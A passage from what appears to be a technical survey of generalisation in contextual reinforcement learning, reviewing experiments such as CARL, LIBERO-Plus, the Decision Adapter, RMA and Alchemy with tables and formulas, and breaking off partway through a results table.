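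The general agent scored at least 30 points lower than the specialists by mean, median and interquartile mean. It also finished around 40% fewer episodes. The gap in finished episodes may look larger because an agent that drops the pole just before the time limit loses only a few points but doesn't finish the episode. A similar experiment with rod length in Pendulum showed a smaller effect.

So agents can solve most of these lengths one at a time, but a single agent that trained on all of them did not learn to solve them all. The experiment doesn't measure generalisation to new lengths, because every agent played only lengths from its own training. It also doesn't show why the general agent did not solve every length. That agent may have needed to know the length, or it may have needed more practice, since dividing the same number of steps among 64 lengths gives only 1/64 as much practice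 with each. Comparing it with an agent that trains on the same lengths and receives the current length as an input would help to separate these explanations.

### Named factors in tests of robots

Tests of robot control have also begun to vary named features, including non-physical ones. Many of these tests concern vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. These models learn mostly by imitating demonstrations instead of maximising reward, but researchers can choose training and test contexts in the same way.

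Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, started from a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. They varied seven factors to produce 10,030 variants. Under the official protocol, which *DIVA* (2026) describes, a model trains only on demonstrations of the original tasks and attempts each variant once. The table shows success rates for a model from the original study and for two from October 2026:

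| Factor | Variants | OpenVLA-OFT (Fei and colleagues) | ABot-M0 (*RoboSeed* (2026)) | *ΔWAM* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 1,599 | 56.4% | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Robot's starting pose | 1,550 | 31.9% | 60.8% | 96.2% |
| Wording of the instruction | 1,537 | 79.5% | 83.9% | 91.2% |
| Lighting | 1,142 | 88.7% | 94.9% | 86.8% |
| Background | 1,076 | 93.3% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Image noise | 1,601 | 75.8% | – | – |
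| Object layout | 1,525 | 74.2% | – | 58.4% |

OpenVLA-OFT solved 97.1% of the original tasks but only 69.6% of the variants, and ABot-M0 solved 96.75% and 80.03%. The overall score of 87.8% reported for *ΔWAM* is inconsistent with its scores for the separate factors, because with the standard number of variants, even a perfect result on image noise would give an overall score of only 83.4%.

An overall score would hide the most useful information here, which is how each model handles each feature. The starting pose was OpenVLA-OFT's greatest weakness but is *ΔWAM*'s greatest strength, while camera position remains a problem for all three models. *RoboLab* (2026) reports a similar contrast in another simulator, where models succeeded in 90–100% of trials under changed lighting but usually needed the wrist camera to stay close to its normal position.

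The name of a factor doesn't explain why a model does well on it. New wording caused relatively little harm, but this doesn't show that the models understand language well. OpenVLA-OFT coped with new wording because it largely ignored the words. Fei and colleagues found that it did about as well with a blank instruction in one group of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task.

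Splitting a factor into parts can be just as informative. Adding distracting objects to the scene reduced several models' performance only slightly, but moving the target object reduced it much more. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised where objects usually are, much like the Procgen agent that went to the corner where the cheese had always been.

Scores for different factors also depend on how much the researchers changed each one. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) make this explicit in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*. They ran 2,331 trials with a real robot arm on three tasks, such as picking up a block, and varied object position, table height and camera position. Object position mattered most and table height least. But the new object positions were about 6 inches from the training area, the new camera position was 2.5 feet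 from the old ones, and the new table height differed by 1 inch. A larger change in height might have reversed the order.

The design includes two of the survey's types of test. The robot trained with tables 1 and 3 inches above a reference height and was also tested with one at 2 inches, which is interpolation across a gap. It trained with objects in the bottom left and top right quarters of the table. Objects in the top left quarter therefore combined a familiar horizontal position with a familiar vertical one, which is combinatorial interpolation by the rule in the friction example. The robot did much worse at 1 inch than at 3 inches, although both heights had the same number of demonstrations.

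### When two features change at once

The two robot studies seem to disagree about combined changes. Liao and colleagues found that the losses from separate changes roughly add up, but Fei and colleagues found that pairs of changes did more harm than independent effects would predict. Fei and colleagues concluded that researchers can't predict generalisation from one factor at a time.

The difference may lie mostly in how they define "independent". Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate without changes, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one change each, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. Fei and colleagues compute a compositionality gap whose formula simplifies to

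$$\Delta = \frac{s_{00}s_{11} - s_{10}s_{01}}{(s_{00} + s_{10} + s_{01} + s_{11})^2}.$$

The gap is zero if each change multiplies the success rate by a fixed factor. Suppose a robot always succeeds without changes and succeeds 80% of the time with either change alone. The gap is then zero if it succeeds 64% of the time with both. If the losses add up instead, it succeeds 60% of the time, and the gap is negative. Additive losses, as in the study by Liao and colleagues, would therefore produce the negative gap that Fei and colleagues report. (Liao and colleagues scored partial progress on each task, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.)

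Testing every combination of features quickly becomes too slow. With only three factors, two of the tasks in the real-robot study had 804 possible settings each, and a trial took about a minute, so a full test of one task took over 13 hours. Liao and colleagues also tried fitting a statistical model to the results so far to choose the most informative setting to test next. This typically matched the accuracy of 100 randomly chosen trials with 20 to 40 fewer trials. Ten features with three values each would have 59,049 combinations, so most studies will have to select a few of them.

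### Features that nobody named

When designers select features by hand, the test can't reveal a weakness to a feature they left out or kept constant. For practical reasons, Benjamins and colleagues chose the most common physical attributes. They note that limb length could also have been a feature of Fetch. Because it isn't one, varying the contexts in CARL's Fetch can't show whether an agent depends on it. Similarly, standard CoinRun can't show whether an agent depends on the position of the coin.

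Kirk and colleagues recommend combining named features with random generation. In MiniHack, a set of tasks based on NetHack, researchers can describe the parts of a level that matter to their question and let a generator fill in the rest. The named features allow precise comparisons, and the generated parts add variety that researchers don't have to specify.

Biedenkapp criticises the choice of features more broadly, because research on contextual reinforcement learning has concentrated on physical quantities, while an agent's situation also includes its role in a team, the resources available to it and the rules it must follow. For example, a self-driving car that leaves Germany may have to obey a speed limit that didn't apply on the Autobahn, which changes how it should drive but not the physics of the car.

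Biedenkapp also distinguishes context by its origin. *Allogenic* context comes from the environment, and the agent can't influence it. Examples are gravity, the layout of a building and the weight of a payload. *Autogenic* context comes from the agent's own behaviour or internal state, such as its battery level, the wear on its motors or the subtask it is working on.

Nearly every context feature in CARL is allogenic, and the tests described so far depend on this. A researcher can set friction to 0.5 for a whole episode, but if they set a delivery robot's battery to 50%, the level then depends on how the robot drives. Two robots that start with the same charge can soon have different charges, so a fixed point on a graph no longer describes the test. In the CMDP of Kirk and colleagues, a battery level that changes during an episode is part of the underlying state, and only its starting value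 could be context. A test could still vary the starting charge, but it would measure both how a robot acts when its battery is low and how well it avoids running low.

### Context that changes during an episode

Allogenic context can also change during an episode, as when a robot moves from pavement to grass. In *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026) use such changes to train agents. They extended CARL so that a feature can follow a schedule within each training episode, such as a wave, a steady drift or jumps to new values at random times.

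They varied pole length in CartPole and the position of a payload on a two-legged walker and a racing car, and trained agents with PPO. The test contexts were fixed for each episode and included values below, inside and above the training range. These are the average scores over all test contexts, using the middle half of the training runs:

| Context during training | CartPole | Walker | Racing car |
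|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, agent observes it | 429.0 | 31.0 | −85.9 |
| Fixed, hidden | 410.0 | 91.9 | 103.6 |
| Best changing schedule, agent observes it | 468.2 | 151.4 | −35.2 |
| Best changing schedule, hidden | 462.9 | 131.1 | 592.3 |

The best changing schedule beat fixed context in all six comparisons, though the racing agents that observed the context failed with either kind of training. In CartPole, agents trained with fixed pole lengths often did well on longer poles early in training and then got worse. Changing the length within episodes greatly reduced this decline.

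The comparison is biased towards the changing schedules, because Mráz and Biedenkapp tried many of them and the table shows the best. The results also vary a lot between runs. For the racing car with fixed, hidden context, the middle half of the results from only five runs ranged from −59 to 379. In a separate search for sequences of schedules, some sequences that looked promising after three or four runs did worse than fixed context when Mráz and Biedenkapp repeated the training with more runs.

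In CartPole, Mráz and Biedenkapp divided the possible states into 20,736 cells. Agents visited between 6.5% and 6.8% of the cells under every kind of training, with no significant difference, so reaching more states doesn't explain why changing the context helped. Mráz and Biedenkapp suggest instead that the changes keep a policy from specialising too narrowly in the training contexts.

Because every test context was fixed, the experiments don't show whether the agents can respond to a change while it is happening. The protocols for named features could be extended to test this by treating the whole schedule of changes as the context, and the speed and size of the changes as its features. An agent might train on small changes in payload, both slow and fast, and then face a large shift halfway through an episode.

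## Does telling the agent its context help it generalise?

A policy that receives the context can always ignore it, so showing an agent its context never lowers the best return it could achieve. It can still lower the return that the agent does achieve after training. Let $J^*_{\text{shown}}$ be the best average test return of any policy that receives the context, and $J^*_{\text{hidden}}$ the best of any policy that doesn't. If the trained policies fall short of these by $L_{\text{shown}}$ and $L_{\text{hidden}}$, the measured benefit of showing the context is

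$$(J^*_{\text{shown}} - J^*_{\text{hidden}}) - (L_{\text{shown}} - L_{\text{hidden}}).$$

The theorem that optimal behaviour may require context applies only to the first bracket, which is zero or positive. The whole expression can still be negative, and that is what an experiment measures.

The first bracket depends on the task. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that has to reach a goal area whose position depends on the context. If the possible areas overlap, an agent without the context can go straight to the overlap and lose very little. If they are far apart, it has to visit them one after another. The second bracket depends on how the agent receives the context and how it learns.

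### The same environments with and without the context

The simplest way to show an agent its context is to append the context values to its observation. Benjamins and colleagues compared CARL's three settings, in which the agent sees no context, every context feature, or only the feature that varied.

The clearest benefit came in Walker, where a simulated two-legged body learns to walk. Viscosity varied between 1 and 2.5 times its default value. Over five training runs, the agents that were given context learned faster and more steadily and reached a higher return. In 200 test contexts, the agent that wasn't given context failed much more often than they did. The agent that received only viscosity was the only one to learn the task without a large drop in test performance, so giving the others extra features seems to have done some harm.

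In Pendulum, rod length varied between 1 and 2.2 times the default. Across 20 runs, there was no meaningful difference in mean return between hiding the length and appending it to the agent's input, though the agents with context did better at some unseen lengths and the agent without it did far better in one part of the range. In some runs the agent never learned a useful policy, which made the means very uncertain.

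Benjamins and colleagues report that context helped in most of the CARL environments they tried. In Super Mario, they trained PPO agents on 16 generated levels and tested them on 16 others, with ten runs each. The context was the array of random numbers from which the generator built each level. Agents with and without this context did almost equally well in training, but those with it got further in the new levels. Unlike a seed, the array has a structure that a network can learn to relate to the level. It may also have given the agents information about parts of the level that were not yet on the screen.

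Mráz and Biedenkapp's 2026 results for fixed training contexts are just as mixed. Showing the agent the context helped slightly in CartPole, but it lowered scores in the other two tasks.

### CartPole with three training sets

Benjamins and colleagues also tested whether it matters how the training contexts are distributed. They varied two features of CartPole, pole length and the update interval (the time between the agent's decisions). One training set covered a full range of both features. In the other two, one feature could vary while the other stayed within a narrow band or at a single value, as in the earlier example with friction and gravity. They drew 1,000 training and 1,000 test contexts and trained each agent ten times for 100,000 steps with C51, a relative of DQN.

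With the full range, both agents did fairly well in the training region and in large areas outside it, and the agent with context did well over a larger area. Both struggled most when long update intervals were combined with very short or very long poles. The agent with context solved more of the settings with long intervals, and its advantage was greatest with the narrowest training set. This surprised Benjamins and colleagues, who expected broader training to lead to broader generalisation. Neither agent was reliable on new combinations.

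Benjamins and colleagues write that they varied pole length and update interval but gave the agent pole length and *gravity* as context. If so, the agent never received the update interval, and its success at long intervals must have another cause. The sentence may be a slip, but this uncertainty makes the result weak evidence that knowing the interval helps.

Two further experiments have a similar problem, because the main text presents them as CartPole and the captions as Pendulum. When gravity and update interval varied, the pattern was the same but weaker. When gravity and pole length varied, the agent *without* context did much better. Benjamins and colleagues suspect that the two features cancel out. In Pendulum's equation, gravity's effect depends on $g/l$, so the features can cancel only when they change in the same direction. Doubling both leaves the effect unchanged, but doubling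 the length while halving gravity reduces it to a quarter. Cancelling would also explain only why an agent doesn't need the context, not why it does worse with it.

### Why appending the context can fail

Appending context features can make the agent's input much larger. Pendulum's ordinary observation describes only the rod's angle and speed, so an agent that also receives all seven context features gets more numbers about the context than about the state. If only the rod's length varies, the other six features never change. When Benjamins and colleagues appended all the features, training often failed completely in some runs.

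The larger input may also need different training settings. Benjamins and colleagues used an automatic method to tune the learning rate and two other settings in three environments, with the context hidden and with it visible. The method found good settings more often and more reliably when the context was hidden, though they could only speculate about why. Biedenkapp also warns that appended context may require very different settings. A study that uses the same settings for both agents may therefore favour one of them. If the settings favour the agent without context, the study will underestimate the benefit of showing the context.

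Features that never change in training cause a less obvious problem. Each unit in the first layer of a neural network adds up its weighted inputs and a learned constant $b$, the bias. Suppose that $k$ irrelevant inputs always equal 1 during training. The unit then computes

$$w_s \cdot s + b + \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j,$$

where $w_s$ contains the weights for the state $s$. The bias and the $k$ extra weights all affect this sum in the same way, so ordinary gradient descent changes them by equal amounts. If the unit has to learn a total shift of $\Delta$, each of them takes on $\Delta/(k+1)$. If the irrelevant inputs are 0 in the test, the unit loses $k/(k+1)$ of what it learned, which is half with one such input and 95% with twenty. It also loses whatever the random initial weights contributed.

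Beukman and colleagues ran almost exactly this test. Their CartPole agents received five real features, of which only pole length varied. They also received up to 100 irrelevant features, which equalled 1 in training and 0 in testing. Without irrelevant features, agents with appended context came close to the maximum return. One irrelevant feature had little effect, but performance dropped sharply with larger numbers. This broadly fits the calculation, although the experiment doesn't isolate the mechanism.

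The test is severe because every irrelevant feature jumps to a value that never occurred in training. In a second version, the features varied randomly around 1 in training and around 0 in testing, and the agents with appended context still had trouble. A context-oblivious agent would not have had this trouble, since it doesn't receive these features. Beukman and colleagues cite earlier work in which context-oblivious agents generalised well in CartPole. In this task, then, a designer who doubts that a feature matters may do best to leave it out.

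### Letting the context change the network

In a network with appended context, the context adds a fixed amount to each unit of the first layer throughout an episode. Beukman and colleagues proposed a design called the Decision Adapter, in which the context instead changes how the network processes the state. The main network receives only the state. Between two of its layers sits a small extra network $A$, the adapter, and a separate network $H$ computes the adapter's weights from the context:

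$$\theta = H(c), \qquad x \leftarrow x + A(x; \theta).$$

Here $x$ is the output of one layer of the main network, and the next layer receives the modified version. $H$ is a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. It learns together with the main network, so experience in one context can improve the adapter in others. For example, a delivery robot could use the same main network on every floor while the friction coefficient determines the adapter's correction.

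The first test of the design used a task that an agent can't solve in all contexts unless it knows the context or learns it from experience. The agent has to keep a number $x$ close to 0, and its action $a$ changes $x$ at the rate $c \cdot a$. A positive action raises $x$ if $c$ is 5 and lowers $x$ if $c$ is −5. The right action therefore has opposite signs in these two contexts, so any state where $x$ is far enough from 0 to need correcting is a conflict state.

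The agents trained with $c$ equal to −5, −1, 1 or 5 and were then tested on 201 values from −10 to 10. Over 16 runs, the context-oblivious agent failed to generalise. The adapter learned quickly and did best, especially outside the training range. The agent with appended context did reasonably well, as did cGate, which multiplies features of the state by features of the context, and FLAP, which uses a separate final layer for each training context and predicts a suitable one for new contexts.

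In a harder version with two context features, $x$ changed at the rate $c_0 a + c_1 a^2$. The actions were complex numbers here, because the square of a real number is never negative and could push $x$ in only one direction. The adapter again came first and appending second, while FLAP and the context-oblivious agent performed poorly.

All of these agents were memoryless. An agent with memory could find the sign of $c$ in the simpler task by making one small push and seeing which way $x$ moves, so the failure of the context-oblivious agent doesn't show that agents need to be given the context.

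The adapter also handled irrelevant features much better. In CartPole, it performed better with 100 irrelevant features than the agent with appended context did with 20. The results were similar for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that was trained with three body masses and tested with 200. This is probably because the state still has a direct path through the main network. Irrelevant inputs that disturb the adapter distort its correction but leave the original $x$ in place.

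The adapter did worse when the context was noisy or incorrect, performing about as well as appending did. Beukman and colleagues divide each context value by the largest one in training, and the adapter tolerated a divisor that was wrong by a factor of two or three, but not by several orders of magnitude. It also overfitted when the training contexts were too similar, and took longer to train.

### Context in a world model

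*Dreaming of Many Worlds* (Prasanna, Farid and colleagues, 2024) adds context to Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains a policy on episodes that the model simulates. Dreamer compresses each observation, together with what came before, into an internal state. It then predicts each following state from the one before, without further observations.

This makes it awkward to append the context to the observation, because the context then enters only there and the internal state has to carry it through each simulated episode. The policy receives only the internal state, so it can't use the context if the internal state loses it. Prasanna and colleagues instead feed the context directly into the policy and into the parts of the model that predict the next internal state, observations and rewards.

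The experiment compared four agents, with ten runs each. One trained only in the default context. The other three trained in 100 contexts, one with the context hidden, one with it appended to its input and one with it built into its model. The table shows test scores when every varied feature lay outside its training range. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 1 matches a specialist trained in a similar context.

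| Varied feature and type of observation | Default context only | Hidden | Appended | Built into the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, pole length, numbers | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| CartPole, pole length, images | 0.059 | 0.169 | 0.210 | 0.374 |
| CartPole, length and gravity, images | 0.038 | 0.149 | 0.257 | 0.334 |
| Walker, gravity, numbers | 0.561 | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.806 |
| Walker, motor strength, numbers | 0.479 | 0.571 | 0.597 | 0.674 |
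| Walker, strength and gravity, numbers | 0.520 | 0.764 | 0.727 | 0.677 |
| Walker, gravity, images | 0.546 | 0.708 | 0.733 | 0.710 |
| Walker, motor strength, images | 0.461 | 0.571 | 0.635 | 0.623 |
| Walker, strength and gravity, images | 0.503 | 0.666 | 0.724 | 0.691 |

Building the context into the model worked best on average across all tasks. But appending the context did better in the three Walker tests with images, and hiding it did best when both Walker features varied and the agent received numbers. In five of the six Walker tests, training in varied contexts raised the score more than showing the context did. There was little room for improvement inside the training range, because agents with hidden context already scored at least 0.945.

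The most surprising result is that giving the agent the pole length as a number more than doubled its score when it observed images, but made almost no difference when it observed numbers, where the score was already close to 1. No single numeric observation reveals the length, but the images show the pole, so its length is implicitly observable and stating it should add little information. The gain with images therefore probably comes from easier learning, not from information that the agent lacked.

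Prasanna and colleagues looked for the cause by having the models redraw images of poles shorter and longer than any in training. The model with appended context drew the shortest or longest pole it had trained on. The model with built-in context drew a blurred but shorter pole, and extended the long pole by adding pixels to its end. They suggest that appending fails because the model's internal state is a discrete code, which limits the model to lengths it has already encoded. The explanation is plausible but rests on a few example images.

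The ranking can also change with the amount of training. When both Walker features varied and the agent received numbers, built-in context scored 0.447 after 100,000 steps, compared with 0.401 for hidden context. After 500,000 steps, built-in context had fallen behind, scoring 0.677 to hidden context's 0.764. The available information was the same at both points, so the change must come from what the agents had learned.

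### Estimating what would happen in nearby contexts

All of these methods need several training contexts, because an agent can't learn the effect of a feature that never changes. Chapman and colleagues' method (NeurIPS 2025) needs only one, because at each step the agent also receives the derivatives of the transition and the reward with respect to the context.

Suppose a delivery robot brakes from 2 metres per second on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5. By the standard formula $v^2/(2\mu g)$, it stops after 41 centimetres. At that point, the derivative gives an increase of about 8 centimetres for each 0.1 reduction in the coefficient, so the estimate for a coefficient of 0.4 is 49 centimetres, close to the true value of 51. For a coefficient of 0.1, on ice, the estimate is 73 centimetres, but the robot would slide for more than 2 metres.

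Chapman and colleagues use such estimates to create training data, a procedure they call context sample enhancement (CSE). The agent records a next state $s'$ and a reward $r$ in the training context $c_0$. The algorithm then picks a small change $\Delta c$ and computes

$$\bar{s}' = s' + \partial_c T \, \Delta c, \qquad \bar{r} = r + \left(\partial_c R + \partial_{s'} R \; \partial_c T\right)\Delta c.$$

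Here $T$ gives the next state and $R$ gives the reward. The reward has two correction terms because the context can affect it both directly and through the next state. The algorithm labels the new sample with the context $c_0 + \Delta c$ and trains on it as if the agent had collected it in that context.

They prove that the resulting error in the estimated value of an action grows at most with the square of the distance from $c_0$. Exact calculations in a small grid world, where the context was the probability of slipping near a cliff, confirmed this rate. The proof assumes that transitions and rewards change smoothly with the context, and it limits how strongly the next state and the policy can depend on the current state. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in most of the experiments, the policy can barely react to the state unless the environment itself dampens differences between states,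 so the guarantee is of little use for those experiments.

They compared CSE with two alternatives, training ten policies per method. The baseline trained only in $c_0$. Local domain randomisation trained in real contexts at a distance of 0.1 from $c_0$, whereas CSE used estimates at that distance.

| Task | Feature changed in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a variable target | Gravity, target | CSE and randomisation beat the baseline; CSE was far ahead for some targets |
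| | Rod length | All similar |
| | Mass | All similar up to about 1.6, then the baseline was best |
| Cart and pole with a target position | Gravity | The baseline was best |
| | Pole length | Randomisation was best |
| | Target position | CSE was best for distant targets |
| Running cheetah | Target speed | CSE and randomisation beat the baseline at most speeds, but not above 2.6 |
| Four-legged ant | Target position | CSE and randomisation beat the baseline everywhere |

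CSE often performed as well as training in real neighbouring contexts, even though it never visits them. It helped most when the context was a goal. This fits the theory, since a new target usually creates conflict states, whereas a policy may still work after a moderate change in mass.

These experiments don't test whether showing the context helps, because every agent received it, including the baseline. A context-oblivious agent would have been a useful addition. The baseline is also a weak comparison. Its context input never changed in training, so it couldn't learn what the input meant, and when the input changed in the test it could disturb the policy much as the irrelevant features did in CartPole. In the simplest task, the reward is the agent's position multiplied by the context, and the training context is zero, so every action earns zero reward and the baseline has nothing to learn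 from.

In the cheetah and ant tasks, the context changed only the reward, so CSE didn't have to estimate how a complex body would move under different physics. In another ant task, where the context was the direction to run in, the part of the reward that depended on the context was exactly proportional to it, so the estimates for a given movement contained no error. Only the pendulum and cart tasks tested estimates of changed physics, and for those Chapman and colleagues could get the derivatives from known equations of motion. Many simulators don't provide such derivatives, and the effect of noise in the derivatives is untested.

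## How well do agents work out a context they are not given?

An agent that doesn't receive its context can often estimate it from what happens during the episode. For the delivery robot, this takes four steps:

1. It acts, for example by braking lightly in the first corridor.
2. It observes the result. Suppose light braking makes the wheels slip 10% of the time on a dry floor and 70% of the time on a wet one, and this time they slip.
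3. It updates its estimate. If wet and dry floors were equally likely beforehand, the probability of a wet floor is now 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1) = 87.5%.
4. It acts on the estimate by slowing down before the corner.

The cycle then repeats. If the wheels grip the next time the robot brakes, the probability of a wet floor falls to 70%.

An agent may fail because it never takes actions that reveal the context, because it draws the wrong conclusion from the evidence, or because it infers the context correctly but still acts badly, for example by taking a corner too fast after concluding that the floor is wet. The test score alone doesn't distinguish these failures, so finding the cause takes further experiments.

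### Recurrent policies and context encoders

Agents that control complex bodies or learn from images rarely compute such probabilities exactly. A neural network has to learn an approximation, and there are two common designs. A recurrent policy carries a summary $h_t$ of the episode from one step to the next:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t, h_t).$$

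Here $o_t$ is the current observation, and $a_{t-1}$ and $r_{t-1}$ are the previous action and reward. The network learns $f$ and $\pi$ together, usually from reward alone. It can learn to test the floor if testing increases reward, but it has to learn from reward what to remember.

The other design has a separate context encoder $\phi$, which turns the last $k$ steps into an estimate $\hat{z}_t$ that the policy receives as an input:

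$$\hat{z}_t = \phi(s_{t-k}, a_{t-k}, \ldots, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t, \hat{z}_t).$$

The encoder can have its own training target, such as predicting the next state. In a simulator, the target can come from the true context.

### Training with the context visible and deploying with it hidden

Kirk and colleagues warned that a real robot doesn't receive the context that a context-conditioned policy needs. *RMA: Rapid Motor Adaptation* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by using the true context only during training. The method enabled a 12 kg four-legged robot to walk on ground it had never encountered.

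Training has two phases, both in simulation. In the first, the simulator supplies 17 numbers: the robot's extra mass and its position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction, and the height of the terrain under the feet. A small network compresses these into a vector $z$ of eight numbers. The policy network receives $z$ along with the robot's joint positions and other sensor readings, and both networks learn from reward.

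In the second phase, an encoder learns to estimate $z$ from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. This is supervised learning, because the simulator can compute the correct $z$ at every step. The real robot then uses the estimate in place of the true $z$, without further training.

In the second phase, Kumar and colleagues had the policy act on the encoder's own estimates of $z$ from the start, when they were still bad, and used the true $z$ only as the training target. This matters a lot because an encoder trained only on episodes in which the policy had the true $z$ would get data on almost nothing but smooth walking, and would not learn to estimate $z$ when the robot stumbles.

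They compared six controllers in simulation, with three training runs and 1,000 episodes per run:

| Controller | What the policy receives about the context | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | The true $z$ | 76.2% |
| RMA | An estimate of $z$ | 73.5% |
| Robust policy | Nothing, but it trained in varied conditions | 62.4% |
| Parameter prediction | Estimates of the 17 physical values | 56.5% |
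| RMA without its encoder | No estimate from recent history | 52.1% |
| Optimised $z$ | A value of $z$ fitted to 40,000 test samples | 41.7% |

RMA closes about 80% of the gap between the robust policy and the expert. Predicting the physical values did worse than not estimating the context at all. Kumar and colleagues conclude that identifying these values exactly is difficult and unnecessary. Some physical parameters have the same effect on what the robot senses, so their separate values can't be recovered, but $z$ only needs to contain what affects how the robot should walk.

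A single policy that received the history directly, without a separate encoder, walked unnaturally and did poorly in simulation, though the paper gives no figures for it.

On the real robot, RMA crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs. In one recorded run, parts of the estimate shifted when the feet began to slip and did not shift back while the surface was slippery. The robot could also carry 12 kg, although it had trained with loads of at most 6 kg. Without the encoder, it mostly stopped moving forward at loads above 8 kg. Most of the indoor tests had only five trials per controller.

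The simulated test isn't strictly a CMDP, because the physical parameters had a 1% chance of changing at each step and so changed about once a second. Inferring a context that keeps changing is harder than inferring a fixed one, which explains why the slow optimisation method came last.

Walking also suits this kind of training because every step produces evidence about the ground. The policy is given the true $z$ in the first phase, so it would not learn to take actions just to identify the context, even if identifying the context required them.

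An encoder that minimises squared error can also cause problems, because it learns to output the average of the possible values when the context is uncertain. If $z$ is equally likely to be −1 or 1, it outputs 0, which may describe a context that never occurs. An average may be a sensible compromise for friction, but it would be useless in the task by Beukman and colleagues where the context reverses the effect of each action.

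### Alchemy

*Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) is a game in which an agent does have to experiment. It sees a table with three stones, twelve potions and a cauldron. Dipping a stone in a potion may change the stone's size, colour or shape, and with it the stone's value, which can be −3, −1, 1 or 15 points. The agent earns the points by dropping the stone in the cauldron.

An episode has ten rounds. At the start, the game draws a "chemistry", which determines which stones can occur, how their appearance relates to their value, and what each colour of potion does. The chemistry stays the same for all rounds, while the stones, the potions and their positions change each round. Wang and colleagues describe the game as a POMDP with random parameters, but the chemistry fits the definition of a hidden context.

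There are 167,424 possible chemistries, but they share some rules. For example, red and green potions always have opposite effects, so an agent that has learned this needs to test only one of them. A marker on each stone shows its current value, so the agent can see whether a potion has helped.

Because Wang and colleagues know exactly how the game draws its chemistries, they could program reference players. An oracle knows the chemistry and searches for the best moves. An ideal observer doesn't know it, but keeps track of every chemistry that fits the evidence so far. A random player dips a stone in random potions until it is worth 15 points or the potions run out. They compared these with two learning agents that have memory, IMPALA and V-MPO, after 20 billion steps of training:

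| Player | Average score per episode |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 288.5 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| V-MPO | 156.2 |
| V-MPO, symbolic version | 155.4 |
| Random player | 145.7 |
| IMPALA | 140.2 |

The oracle beats the ideal observer by only about 4 points, or 1.4%, so having to work out the context lowers the achievable score very little in this game. Yet V-MPO covers less than 8% of the distance from the random player to the ideal observer, even though the information it needs is available.

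V-MPO did no better in the symbolic version, where the agent receives a list of the stones and potions and only has to name which stone and potion to combine. The difficulty of seeing and moving objects therefore doesn't explain its poor results either.

Wang and colleagues then looked at which step was failing by feeding the agent's moves to the ideal observer's belief update. The moves revealed the chemistry quite effectively, so the agent had gathered the evidence but did not use it. It used more potions than the ideal observer in the first round and, unlike the ideal observer, used just as many in the last round as in the first.

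To find out whether it could act on the right conclusion, they supplied the conclusion. They give these results mainly as charts:

| Help given to V-MPO | Symbolic version | 3D version |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to the random player | Close to the random player |
| The ideal observer's belief | Much higher | Some improvement |
| The true chemistry | Close to the ideal observer | Some improvement |
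| Belief or chemistry, plus the symbolic list | – | Close to the ideal observer |
| Extra training task: count the stones and potions of each kind | Close to the ideal observer | Large improvement |

In the symbolic version, then, the agent failed to infer the chemistry but could act well once it was given it. In the 3D version, the agent also had trouble connecting the chemistry to the objects in the image, since it could not fully use the chemistry until it also received the symbolic list. The long sequences of movements did not cause this trouble, because they were the same with and without the list.

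The last row is the most surprising, because counting stones and potions involves no hidden information, yet practising it brought the symbolic agent close to the ideal observer without any help in the test. Practising to predict the chemistry itself helped less. Wang and colleagues suggest that predicting the chemistry may be as hard as playing the game well, while counting is easy and produces a useful internal description of the objects. V-MPO's memory was evidently large enough for the task, but ordinary training did not produce a good description of the objects to reason about.

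They also report that the agent given the ideal observer's belief behaved as if it knew that potions come in opposite pairs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because that belief already incorporated the pairing.

The agent with the true chemistry had no need to experiment. It did not reduce its potion use between the first and last rounds, and its moves revealed less about the chemistry. If a researcher trained a policy this way and then replaced the chemistry with an estimate, as in RMA, the policy might never make the moves the estimate depends on.

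### No context, given context and inferred context

Neither experiment varies a single feature and compares all the main options under the same conditions. Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024) come closer in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained SAC agents in four CARL environments, with the context hidden, appended to the observation, or inferred by an encoder from 20 recorded transitions.

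They tried two ways to train the encoder. In the first, it learns to predict the next state and then stays fixed while the policy learns. In the second, their own proposal, it learns together with the policy from the policy's training signal, so it should keep whatever helps the agent act. The table shows the total return over the course of training, in thousands and averaged over ten runs:

| Environment and varied feature | Hidden | Given | Inferred, encoder trained separately | Inferred, encoder trained with policy |
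|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, time step | 287.2 | 283.8 | 285.0 | 285.5 |
| Pendulum, rod length | −115.6 | −80.7 | −108.8 | −78.9 |
| Mountain car, engine power | 1.7 | 1,104.6 | 103.5 | 510.7 |
| Ant, torso mass | 57.6 | −20.7 | 53.7 | 62.3 |

In CartPole, the four agents performed within about 1% of each other, so inferring the context could barely help. In Pendulum, the agent with the jointly trained encoder did as well as the one given the true rod length. Contexts conflicted most clearly in the mountain car task, where the car's power could be negative, so that pressing forward drove it backward. An agent with hidden context earned almost nothing there, while the joint method reached 46% of the return of the agent given the power. In Ant, the agent given the true mass did worst, another case in which appending the context hurt learning.

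For the test, Ndir and colleagues tabulate only the two inference methods. A score of 0 matches a random agent and 1 matches an agent trained in the default context alone:

| Environment | Separate encoder, inside / outside the training range | Joint encoder, inside / outside the training range |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1.04 / 1.01 | 1.05 / 1.09 |
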